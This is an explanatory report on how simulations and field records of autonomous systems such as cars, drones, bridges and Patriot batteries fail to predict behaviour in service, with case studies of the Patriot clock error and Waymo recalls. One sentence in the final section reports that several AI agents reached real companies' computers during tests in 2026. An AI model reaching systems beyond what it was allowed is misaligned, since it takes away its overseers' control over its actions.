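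Another common measure is the correlation between simulated and real scores across several control programs. Suppose three programs succeed in 70%, 80% and 90% of simulated runs, and in 50%, 60% and 70% of real ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, and the simulator identifies the best program. But that program fails in 30% of real runs, three times as often as in simulation. Such a simulator may be good enough for a developer choosing between designs, but not for a regulator deciding whether the best design is safe.

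A machine can also work well despite a large reality gap. Programs trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. Aljalbout and colleagues cite results in which a model that was accurate near the most successful behaviour led to better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere. Transferring a skill to a real machine is therefore easier than predicting how often the machine will fail.

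### Fitting the model to measurements

One way to narrow the gap is to measure the real machine and adjust the simulator until the two agree, which engineers call system identification. Suppose the simulator calculates stopping distance as

d = vt + v² / (2μg)

where t is the delay before the brakes act. A real car, braking from 20 m/s, stops in 51 m. A grip of 0.5 with a half-second delay fits this measurement, but so does a grip of 0.4 with no delay. At 30 m/s the version with the delay predicts 107 m and the other predicts 115 m, so a test at that speed would help to separate them. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a robot pushing a block across a table, where the resistance could come from a heavy block, a rough table or both.

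More tests do not correct an error if the formula has no variable for its cause. Suppose that hot brakes reduce the effective grip from 0.5 to 0.3. Ignoring the delay, the car then needs 68 m instead of 41 m to stop from 20 m/s. If half the tests used hot brakes and the engineers fit a single grip value μ to all of them, they get about 0.37. The simulator then predicts 54 m every time, which matches the average but is about 14 m off for each stop.

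The engineers might notice that the results fall into two groups and look for the reason. They could also train a neural network to predict the simulator's errors and correct for them. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such "residual" models for the aerodynamic forces on fast drones and for soft robot arms. A residual model can capture an effect that nobody has written an equation for, but it needs an input related to the cause. A network that receives the number of recent stops can learn that the brakes fade, while one that receives only the speed will learn to predict 54 m.

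### Training across randomised conditions

Engineers can also train the control program on many values of μ instead of looking for the right one. In domain randomisation, each simulated run uses friction, weight, delays, lighting and other settings picked at random from chosen ranges, and the training favours programs that do well across all the runs. Engineers used this method to train the champion drone and some of the best-known walking robots.

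If μ varies between 0.3 and 0.6 in training, the car can learn to cope with hot brakes even though the simulator has no variable for temperature, because hot brakes lengthen the stopping distance, as poor grip does. However, the car has to drive more slowly. To stop within 41 m when μ is 0.3, it can go no faster than about 15.5 m/s, and it will keep to that limit on every road if it cannot detect which ones have better grip. Some programs reduce this slowdown by estimating the current conditions from the machine's recent responses.

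Training of this kind does not prepare the car for values outside the range, such as the 0.1 of an icy road. It also does not help with a factor that no setting in the simulator can imitate. The Crazyflie hit the wall because its position estimate was wrong. If a simulator gives the controller the drone's true position, engineers can vary the weight, lighting and furniture over a million flights without producing that error. Domain randomisation can reduce only the kinds of reality gap for which the simulator has a variable, although Aljalbout and colleagues write that it can reduce all kinds.

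### Digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, updated with data from that system. A simulator can describe any bridge built to a certain design, while a digital twin describes one bridge in its current condition. Ma, Flanigan and Bergés (2025), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Digital Twins with Context-Aware, Physics-Guided Deep Learning*, contrast digital twins with robot training, where engineers usually transfer a program from the simulator to the robot once and only need it to do its job. A twin has to stay accurate for years because people keep using it to answer questions such as when to repair a bridge. Ma and colleagues note that most of the models roboticists call digital twins are not continually corrected.

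They concentrate on context mismatch, which occurs when a system's surroundings, age or use no longer agree with the assumptions in its twin. Their method corrects the twin in a repeating cycle:

1. A neural network estimates the current context, such as temperature and load, from the sensor readings.
2. The twin's simulator uses that context to calculate what each sensor should read.
3. The program squares the difference between the calculated and actual reading for each sensor.
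4. If any result exceeds a limit based on recent errors, the program retrains the network, estimates the context again and updates the simulator.

The network learns partly from simulated readings, because the engineers know the context that produced them. During training, a small, fast simulator also checks the network's estimates of the context, and the training penalises any estimate that would not reproduce the actual readings.

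Step 4 might miss a slow change, since the limit is based on recent errors and can rise with them. Recalibration also comes too late for some dangers. For example, a car that estimates grip from its own braking detects ice only once it is braking on it.

Recalibration can even hide a fault. Suppose a bridge sags by 0.1 mm for every kilonewton of load, and its twin has a variable for load but none for a weakened joint. Under 100 kN the bridge sags 10 mm, as the twin predicts. Then a joint weakens, and the bridge sags 12 mm under the same load. The program raises its estimate of the load to 120 kN, so prediction and reading agree again and the alarm stops. For a load of 200 kN, the twin would still predict a sag of 20 mm, but the real bridge would sag 24 mm.

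Ma and colleagues recognise that several contexts can produce the same readings. Their physical check would not catch this error, because 120 kN is a possible load and reproduces the reading exactly. Someone would have to measure the load separately.

### A test on a simulated bridge

Ma and colleagues tested their method on the Newell-Simon Bridge, a steel footbridge at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They used 50% of their data for initial training, 20% to imitate readings arriving during operation, and 30% for the final test. Partway through the imitated operation, they deliberately changed the sensor noise or operating conditions. They compared their full method with a version without the physical check and with their earlier method. The figures are mean squared differences between the twin's readings and the bridge's, in mm², averaged over ten random divisions of the data.

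| | Earlier method | New method, no physical check | New method, with physical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 352 | 512 | 297 |
| Recalibrated during operation | 301 | 520 | 259 |
| Recalibrated, and storing new contexts for later use | 298 | 526 | 261 |

With the physical check, recalibration reduced the squared error by 13%. In millimetres, the error fell from about 17.2 to 16.1, a small gain for such a complex method. Without the check, recalibration made the match slightly worse. Storing new contexts made almost no difference, although Ma and colleagues expect it to help when old conditions return. The full method took an average of 49 samples to detect a change, compared with 57 for the earlier method.

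The "physical" bridge in this experiment was itself a detailed computer model with artificial noise. The results therefore show that one simulation can follow another, but they do not establish the abstract's claim of "better real-world alignment", since a real bridge can change in ways that neither model includes.

### Simulators learned from data

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen next, so nobody has to choose all the variables in advance. It could therefore include things its designers never considered. A model trained on a month of radar recordings from Thule would probably have included the moon, although one trained on only the station's first four days might not have.

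Aljalbout and colleagues think that learning from real data could give world models a smaller reality gap than ordinary simulators. But they list serious weaknesses: errors accumulate over long predictions, the models do poorly in new environments, and they need a lot of data. The survey includes no measurements of how closely any world model matches reality, so it would be premature to rely on one as evidence of safety.

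### Two views of simulated testing

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a whole autonomous system, because existing rigorous methods cannot handle a changing collection of machines and people in unpredictable surroundings. Their proposed test system has a simulator, a scenario generator that steers it towards risky situations, and a monitor that checks every run against formal rules, such as a minimum distance between vehicles.

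Bozga and Sifakis (2021), in *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, do not accept a low accident rate per simulated mile as proof of safety, because some miles test a car much harder than others. They say that even billions of accident-free simulated miles are inconclusive unless someone can explain how simulated miles relate to real ones.

Smith's objection that simulation never tests the link between model and world applies to how Sifakis and Harel propose to choose test scenarios. To avoid running every possible case, they would group scenarios that should have the same result and test one from each group. For example, scenarios in which three cars follow one another in a lane might form one group if the cars' speeds and positions are similar from one scenario to the next. But if the model has no variable for ice, an icy lane and a dry lane fall into the same group,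 so a safe run on the dry lane counts for both, and the simulator cannot reveal the error.

The two positions are compatible, because simulation can be the best available way to test a whole system and still need support from evidence it cannot produce. Measurements provide the independent access to the world that Ladkin thought people need to judge a model. When engineers compare a simulated drive with a recording of a real one, they test the link between model and world that concerned Smith, but only under the conditions of that drive.

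Such a comparison only has to show that the simulator is adequate for a particular purpose. *The Truth about Models*, an American Scientist letter about simulation, recommends the same test.

### The York guidance

The University of York's guidance for developers takes the same approach. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.7 Using simulation* requires that simulations "provide a representation of the real world sufficient for their use". In a test of a car's sensing, the simulated data must match raw data from the real sensors in detail, and the model must accurately include the effects of the environment. That test doesn't need a detailed model of how the car moves, but a test of braking would.

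Developers decide what to include in a simulation by starting from the hazards, according to the University of York's *2.7 Using simulation*, which covers robots that work beside people. One hazard is an operator standing close to a working welder, so the simulator needs variables for the operator's distance from the welder and whether the welder is on. A monitor can then flag every moment when the welder is on and the operator is less than a metre away. It will sometimes flag an operator who is safe behind a barrier, but this errs on the side of caution.

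The same guidance gives a good partial answer to the problem of missing variables. An oily part might slip from the robot's gripper, and simulating this accurately would need complex physics. Developers can instead make the simulated robot drop parts at random and check that its movements never turn one into a dangerous projectile. This works even if they don't know why the robot might drop a part, as long as they have anticipated that it could.

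In *2.7 Using simulation*, Ryan, Fetcher and Imai ask for evidence that simulation software for driverless vehicles is well made, that its sensor data are realistic, and that people can trust both the passes and the failures it reports. Their trial with a golf cart illustrates how hard this can be. The cart sets its speed by comparing distances measured by its cameras with those measured by a lidar, a laser scanner.

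In the virtual test, the lidar simulation was so slow that the team kept only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. Even on a powerful computer, 57 seconds of data took about a minute to process, which would put the system half a minute behind after ten minutes. The timing also varied between runs, so the tests were not repeatable. If the team changed the software and got a different result, they could not assume that the change had caused it.

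The team also tested the real cart on rollers in a room, with a panel in front of the cart to represent a person or a car. The room was too short for normal driving distances, so they scaled down the distances at which the cart should slow and stop. The cart's vision sensors had been fairly accurate at the original distances, but their readings varied widely at the shorter ones. A faster computer would have helped with the virtual test, but it would not have fixed this problem. A physical test can therefore have its own reality gap.

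The York guidance largely reconciles the two positions. Developers can rely on simulation, as Sifakis and Harel think they must, but they should provide evidence from outside the simulator that it matches the world. The guidance sets no general figure for how close the match should be. Developers choose what to compare based on hazards that people have already identified, so a team could follow all of the guidance and still leave out something no one had thought of, like the moon.

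It is also unclear how well developers can supply the evidence. Zenzic (2022), a British organisation for self-driving vehicles, found little evidence in industry or academia of how to validate a simulator. Its report includes a method for checking simulated scenery by comparing lidar scans of a real place with a digital copy. This could reveal a missing wall, but not an error in how simulated pedestrians behave. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a workshop report, gives the reality gap as one reason engineers still find faults in the field after extensive simulation, and describes field testing as the gold standard for robotics.

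## Why operation is most of a system's life and what changes during it

Field tests find faults that simulations miss, but the machine stays in use for years or decades after the tests end. It encounters most situations after its engineers have approved it.

### Years and money after delivery

The average car or light truck on American roads is 12.8 years old, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025). These vehicles are still running, so their full lifetimes will be longer. The same figures allow a rough estimate of the average lifetime. Owners register about 16 million new vehicles a year and scrap about 13 million, or 4.5% of the 289 million in use. If the fleet's size were constant, the two numbers would be equal, and dividing the fleet by either would give the average lifetime. Dividing by new registrations gives 18 years and dividing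 by scrapped vehicles gives 22, so the average is probably around 20.

Weapons last longer, with a nominal life cycle of more than 30 years according to Dallosta and Simcik (2012), writing in a US defence acquisition magazine. The Patriot air-defence system went from design in 1969 to first production in 1976, according to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper on the system's best-known failure. That failure came 15 years after first production, and armies still use the Patriot.

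Operation also seems to account for most of a system's cost, though the evidence for this is less certain. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026), by the US Congress's auditors, GAO, puts operating and support costs at about 70% of a weapon system's lifetime cost. That is probably too high for an average. *Investigation into the Ratio of Operating and Support Costs to Life-Cycle Costs* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2014) used recorded costs and found a mean of about 55% across 37 Air Force and Navy programmes, with large differences between programmes. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Ratio of sustainment to acquisition costs* (2020), Jones, White and colleagues trace the 70% figure to estimates by programme offices and other official sources.

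The disagreement may come partly from how long people expect a system to last, which Jones and colleagues name as one cause of the variation. If a system costs $45 million to buy and $55 million to run for 20 years, operation is 55% of the total. If the owner keeps it for 40 years at the same yearly cost, operation costs $110 million, or 71% of the total.

Owners often keep systems longer than they planned, so expected service life is another design assumption that can prove wrong. The US Department of Defense reviewed 36 weapon systems in 2023 and 2024 and found critical growth in operating costs for 14 of them, meaning costs at least 25% above the latest independent estimate or 50% above the original one. The US Government Accountability Office lists extensions to operational life among the common causes.

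### When design continues during operation

The claim that operation is most of a system's life is weakest for software that its makers update every week, because they never finish designing it. If a company spends two months developing each version of a driving program and replaces it after a week, each version spends most of its life in development. Even the Pentagon mixes design and operation in its accounts, since it includes the cost of modifying hardware and software to keep a system current under "operating and support". Abeywickrama and colleagues describe autonomous systems as long-lived and continuously running, but also as evolving while they run.

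Counting exposure avoids this problem. Exposure is the amount of real use, in miles, hours or decisions, during which something could go wrong. Suppose a company tests its cars for 20 million miles, then sells 100,000 of them, and each drives 10,000 miles a year for 18 years. The customers' cars cover 18 billion miles, about 900 times as many as the test cars. Customers still drive more than testers if the company updates the software every week. In one week, customers drive about 19 million miles with the latest version, while a test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour could drive about 420,000.

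The difference matters most for rare dangers. If a kind of obstacle appears once in 100 million miles, the 20 million test miles have only an 18% chance of including it, but the customers will meet it about ten times a year.

### How much a clean record proves

If a company's cars have driven many miles without killing anyone, that record limits how large the risk of a death is likely to be, though it cannot show that the risk is zero.

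Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and suppose it is the same for every mile. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nF) when F is small. If F were large, a clean record would be surprising. The usual convention is to rule out any value of F that would produce a record this good less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−nF) = 0.05 gives nF = 2.996, so the highest value that survives is

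F ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. It is 3 failures per 1,000 miles after 1,000 miles without a failure, and 3 per million miles after a million miles without one.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, running around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so showing that driverless cars match the human rates for these would take fewer miles, 3.9 million without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

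The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. One death raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.74/n, which raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if a fleet really is 20% safer, a test of about 5 billion miles would detect the improvement only half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 11 billion miles.

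*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these, from RAND and others, use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without that approximation. It also matters little for the 5 billion miles, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have about 43 deaths over that distance, and they use the approximation only above 30 deaths. But the objection holds for much safer cars. For a fleet 90% safer, their formula gives only 31 million miles, with an expected 0.03 deaths. That can't be correct, since even with no deaths in 31 million miles, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate would be nine times the human rate.

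Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. This was true in 2016, when Google's 55 test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Commercial fleets have since driven far more, but they did so while carrying passengers, so much of the evidence about deaths came from operation.

The human benchmark has also fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reports 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025. To pass the test, a fleet would need to drive about 252 million miles without a death at the 2024 rate, and about 272 million at the 2025 rate. A fleet could therefore pass against one year's rate and fail against the next, even if its own driving stayed the same.

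These calculations assume that every mile, past or future, carries the same risk. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles on dry roads without a death, then moves to a colder region where 1% of its miles are on ice. If the rate on ice is 200 deaths per 100 million miles, the ice alone adds 2 deaths per 100 million miles to the overall rate. That is nearly twice the upper limit calculated from the first 275 million miles, which holds only for dry roads.

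A software update raises the same problem. If engineers count only the miles driven by the current version, a 100-car fleet with weekly updates never has more than 420,000 miles of evidence. The upper bound on the death rate is then about 700 per 100 million miles, more than 600 times the human rate. Discarding all earlier miles is too strict, because most updates leave most of the program unchanged. But to keep those miles, engineers need a reason to think that the update did not affect safety, and they can't get that reason from the mileage.

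### Events of kinds that nobody has logged

The 3/n bound applies to a kind of failure already named, such as a death. Engineers also want to know how often a machine will meet something new. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953, now called the Good–Turing estimate because it developed an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose a delivery robot has logged 10,000 events, and engineers have sorted them into types such as "dog on pavement" and "gate closed". Fifty of the types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next event belongs to a type not yet in the log is the number of types seen once, divided by the number of events:

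50 / 10,000 = 0.5%

This works because we can remove a random event from the log and treat it as the next one to happen. It will look new only if its type appears nowhere else in the log. That is true of 50 of the 10,000 events, so the chance is 0.5%. Strictly, this is the chance for a log of 9,999 events, but one more event makes almost no difference.

If the robot logs 200 events a day, it should encounter about one new type each day. The log contains no examples of these types, but we can use it to estimate roughly how often they will appear. This estimate is the closest we can get to measuring what a model leaves out.

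However, the estimate does not distinguish harmless new events from deadly ones, and it depends on how people sort events. If engineers file a mattress in the road under "debris", it doesn't count as new, even if the robot cannot climb over it. At Thule, a log that sorted radar echoes only by size would have put the moon under "large object".

Like the 3/n bound, the Good–Turing estimate assumes that conditions stay the same. The argument about removing a random event works only if the next event is interchangeable with those already in the log. If the robot moves from a suburb to a harbour, the 0.5% estimate still describes the suburb. Such a move can sometimes be seen in the log. Under constant conditions, the 50 one-time events should be spread evenly, with about five in every thousand entries. If 40 of them fall in the last thousand, the surroundings have probably changed, although this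 check alone is not a reliable way to detect change.

### What changes in service

Conditions rarely stay the same for 20 years, partly because the machine wears out. Companies usually test new vehicles, but the average vehicle in use is nearly 13 years old. Its brakes may be weaker and its camera lenses scratched, so a failure rate measured on new cars is a poor estimate of the older vehicle's failure rate.

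Software does not wear out, but people update it, and the updates don't reach every machine at once. The US Army's CROWS, a remotely operated gun mount, has about 30 years of service left. The Army reported that a software update would fix one of the mount's main maintenance problems, but GAO found in 2026 that units had not finished installing it. GAO estimated that finishing the installation would save more than 130 million dollars over the rest of the programme. Until such an update is complete, updated machines behave differently from the rest, so a record from one group is weaker evidence about the other.

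Machines also go to new places. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, point out that systems which move around and exist in large numbers will meet many locations, each with its own unpredictable conditions, such as badly marked diversions, or accidents and floods that the emergency services have not reached yet. These conditions can also occur together. If 20 conditions may each be present or absent, there are more than a million combinations, so testing each condition separately would cover almost none of them.

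People also find new uses for a machine. Harel and colleagues imagine that emergency work has blocked a factory delivery vehicle's usual route, so a worker needs to send it up a wheelchair ramp. The request is reasonable and may be safe. But if the designers calculated the vehicle's braking for flat floors, the worker is unknowingly using it outside the conditions they assumed.

Other people's habits change too, and they can become either less or more careful. Some may "take more liberties" with autonomous machines, as Harel and colleagues put it, and step out in front of driverless cars. Others may avoid the machines more than they avoid human drivers. If they do, an early safety record partly reflects their caution and could get worse as they relax.

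*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, warns that a system's surroundings may change abruptly and drastically as well as gradually. It concludes that assurance, meaning justified confidence in a system, is "not once and for all". An argument that a system is safe is useful only in the context it was made for, so the report calls for updating these arguments as the context changes.

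### Lehman's laws and the uncertainty principle

The computer scientist Meir Lehman had reached a similar view of ordinary software decades earlier, after studying how large programs such as IBM's operating system OS/360 changed from release to release. *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980) distinguishes programs that have a complete mathematical specification from programs that become part of the world they serve. The first kind, such as a program that finds a greatest common divisor, can be finished. Using the second kind, such as a program that runs an airport or drives a car, changes what people do and what they then want from it, so it cannot be finished.

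The 1980 paper has five laws about programs that become part of the world. Lehman and his colleagues later reworded them and extended the list to eight:

1. People must keep adapting the program, or it becomes steadily less satisfactory.
2. The program becomes more complex as it changes, unless people work to prevent this.
3. The process of change regulates itself, so its measurements follow regular trends.
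4. The average rate of work on the program stays about constant over its life.
5. The amount of new material in each release stays about constant, because developers and users have to keep up with it.
6. The program's functions must keep growing to satisfy its users.
7. Its quality seems to decline unless people maintain it carefully and adapt it to changes in its surroundings.
8. The whole process is a feedback system, with many loops and many people involved.

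These are generalisations about organisations and are far less certain than laws of physics. The fourth and fifth are the easiest to doubt, since a company can hire more programmers or release a very large update. The first is much harder to escape, because the world keeps changing after a program is written, even if the company leaves the program alone. The second explains why the obvious remedy, constant updating, creates its own risks.

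At the end of the 1980s, Lehman added an uncertainty principle, that nobody can be certain the next result of a program of this kind will be satisfactory, however well the program has worked so far. Like Smith and Poddey, Lehman reasoned that the world has endless detail, which a finite program can handle only by making assumptions. Lehman also argued that an assumption can be true at delivery and become false later, even if nobody changes the code.

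Lehman's principle does not measure how uncertain a system is. It applies to both a pocket calculator and a missile battery, so an operator cannot use it to decide which one to worry about. The 3/n bound and the Good–Turing estimate do quantify uncertainty, but only if operating conditions stay the same.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery responsible for protecting the air base there, did not fire at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

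When a Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be next, using its last position, its velocity and the time that has passed. It then looks only inside a "range gate" around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a real Scud and continues to track it. If nothing appears there, the computer drops the first detection as a false alarm, so a bad prediction can cause it to dismiss a real missile.

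The battery's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. But 0.1 is one of the numbers whose binary digits never end (0.000110011001100…), and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. By the calculation in the University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths of a second, and

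3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO lists the error and the resulting shift of the range gate for different running times:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot lost its target when its range gate shifted by 50%, or about 137 m; a shift of 55 m was 20%. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted by about five times that limit. The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s, but GAO's text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour (1,676 m/s). At the lower speed, the shift would be about 575 m, still more than four times the limit.

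In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), Skeel noticed a puzzle in this account. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both times are wrong by nearly the same amount, almost all of the error disappears when the program subtracts one from the other. Suppose the pulses come one second apart after 100 hours. The program converts the first time to 359,999.6567 seconds and the second to 360,000.6567. Both are about a third of a second too low, but the difference is almost exactly one second.

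Skeel found the explanation in a software update. Programmers had written the Patriot's code in assembly language about 20 years earlier and modified it for the war to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One modification was a more accurate way to convert the clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not put it in all of them. The computer could then convert the first pulse the old way, to 359,999.6567, and the second the new way, to 360,001.0000. The difference was 1.3433 seconds, and the computer looked for the Scud more than half a kilometre from where it was.

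GAO does not mention the partial update, but Skeel's account fits its figures and explains how a tiny rounding error could matter. It also illustrates Lehman's second law. Two errors had cancelled each other for years, as the drone's short readings and wide turns did, until a correction to one exposed the other. Engineers who had treated the Patriot's earlier record as evidence about the updated version would have been badly misled.

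Even with the mismatched conversions, the Patriot would have worked in the conditions its designers had in mind. They built it to move around Europe, staying only a few hours in one place, and to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. After four hours, the error against a target at that speed would have been about 9 m. In Saudi Arabia, the Army put its batteries in fixed positions and left them running. The Scud was 2.5 times as fast and the running time was 25 times as long. The error is proportional to both speed and running time, so it was about 62 times as large.

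The place, the target, the pattern of use and the software had all changed. The Army knew about each change because it had made most of them itself, but nobody there connected them with the clock.

It did have a warning. American commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots, because they thought the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing the 20% shift after eight hours of continuous running. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, one line of arithmetic gives the point at which the Patriot goes blind:

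8 hours × 50 / 20 = 20 hours

According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to work this out. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed other users were not running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. They did not specify a length of time, because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets.

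A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and would have set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken less than five minutes a day and kept the shift at or below 55 m. Alpha Battery's crew could have done this with the old software if someone had told them how often to restart.

The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO reports the Army's explanation that wartime transport took time to arrange. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *patriot missiles tragic failure might have been averted* (1991), the tape had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, so the last two days of the delay appear to have been within the country. Saǧlam adds that the tapes did not have the highest delivery priority. After the failure, the Army ran an endurance test to check for other problems that appear only after long running times.

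A correct clock would have given Alpha Battery a target to fire at, but the barracks might still have been hit. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. Iraq had lengthened its missiles to increase their range, and Saǧlam says they often broke up on the way down, so an interceptor had to chase the piece carrying the warhead.

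## Failures of driverless cars and AI agents in service

A partial software update exposed an error in the Patriot that had been harmless for years, and a 2025 update to Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar effect. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers in 15 American metro areas. When it finds a safety defect, it files a recall with NHTSA, but it owns all the cars and can send them new software without bringing them to a garage. AI agents failed in a different way in 2026, when several reached real companies' computers during tests.

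### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and folds the arm away. Waymo programmed its cars to do this, and also to keep out of the way of school buses and other priority vehicles. Each rule is sensible, but they conflict if a car waiting for a bus also calculates that it is blocking the bus. The design relied on this not happening, or on the car continuing to wait if it did.

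In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains how the assumption failed. The rule about keeping out of the way had caused no trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to clear the road. Testing the two rules separately would not have revealed the fault, which came from how they combined with the new predictions.

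Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then passed it while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event, but the company only later recognised it as the first of its kind. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) cites media reports as the reason the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October. The cars received 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November.

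By 17 November, every affected car had corrected software that no longer prioritised keeping out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo said its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November that occurred after Waymo said it had updated the software. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter listing 19 incidents and asked whether the company had stopped driving at the times the letter requested. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

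In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school bus incidents the regulator had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it has had no citations since March, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

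The repair could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them occurred after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the correction had been in place for about 50 weeks when the query opened. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the first period and 12 in the second. The rate would have fallen from about 1.1 a week to 0.24, though allowing for school holidays would make the fall somewhat smaller. The true counts are not public, so nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can calculate the actual rates.

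The correction may well have resolved the conflict between the two rules, but later incidents show that Waymo's cars still did not always wait for school buses. Either the correction was incomplete or there was a second cause, and NHTSA's query is meant to determine which.

### Into the construction zones

In spring 2026 Waymo dealt with two problems on faster roads. The first was that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the recall in May. As NHTSA recorded in its acknowledgement, the company had reduced the cars' operational design domain by updating its maps and tightening the weather limits on where and when they could drive. This repair is quick and requires no understanding of the fault, but it works only if Waymo can tell in advance which roads are likely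 to flood.

The second problem was roadworks. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Freeways are in some ways easier for a computer than city streets because they have no crossings and few pedestrians, but their construction zones are an exception. Knutsson points out in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that lanes, cones and signs can change quickly there.

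Waymo's recall reports and the press coverage of its November filings give the following sequence for 2026.

| Date | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passed ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix | Waymo reviewed it together with the next five |
| 19 April | Five cars did the same in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures |
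| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars entered closed lanes eight times | Waymo included these in a new recall in November |
| 9 November | Cars entered closed lanes three more times | California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |

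The Phoenix closures were planned, so somebody knew about them before the cars arrived. The design assumed that the cars would either have that information or recognise the signs on the ramp, but they did neither. The repair made after Phoenix did not prevent another failure in May, in a different situation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes, which may have acted together: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

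The second cause resembles the school-bus fault. Moving into the next lane to avoid a hazard is usually right, because that lane is usually open. A car could pass many tests with a hazard in its lane, and many others with a lane closed by cones, and still do the wrong thing when it met both. Waymo has not published those tests, so this is only a likely explanation, but it fits the warning from Harel and colleagues that conditions can occur in untried combinations.

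Waymo filed the recall with NHTSA on 17 June, began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driving without a human by 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them more weight against other hazards. It also made a car slow down if it detected that it might already be in one, which helps even when the car has entered for a reason nobody anticipated. Waymo also changed its operations so that staff could identify planned closures beforehand and give more remote help to a car that drove into one.

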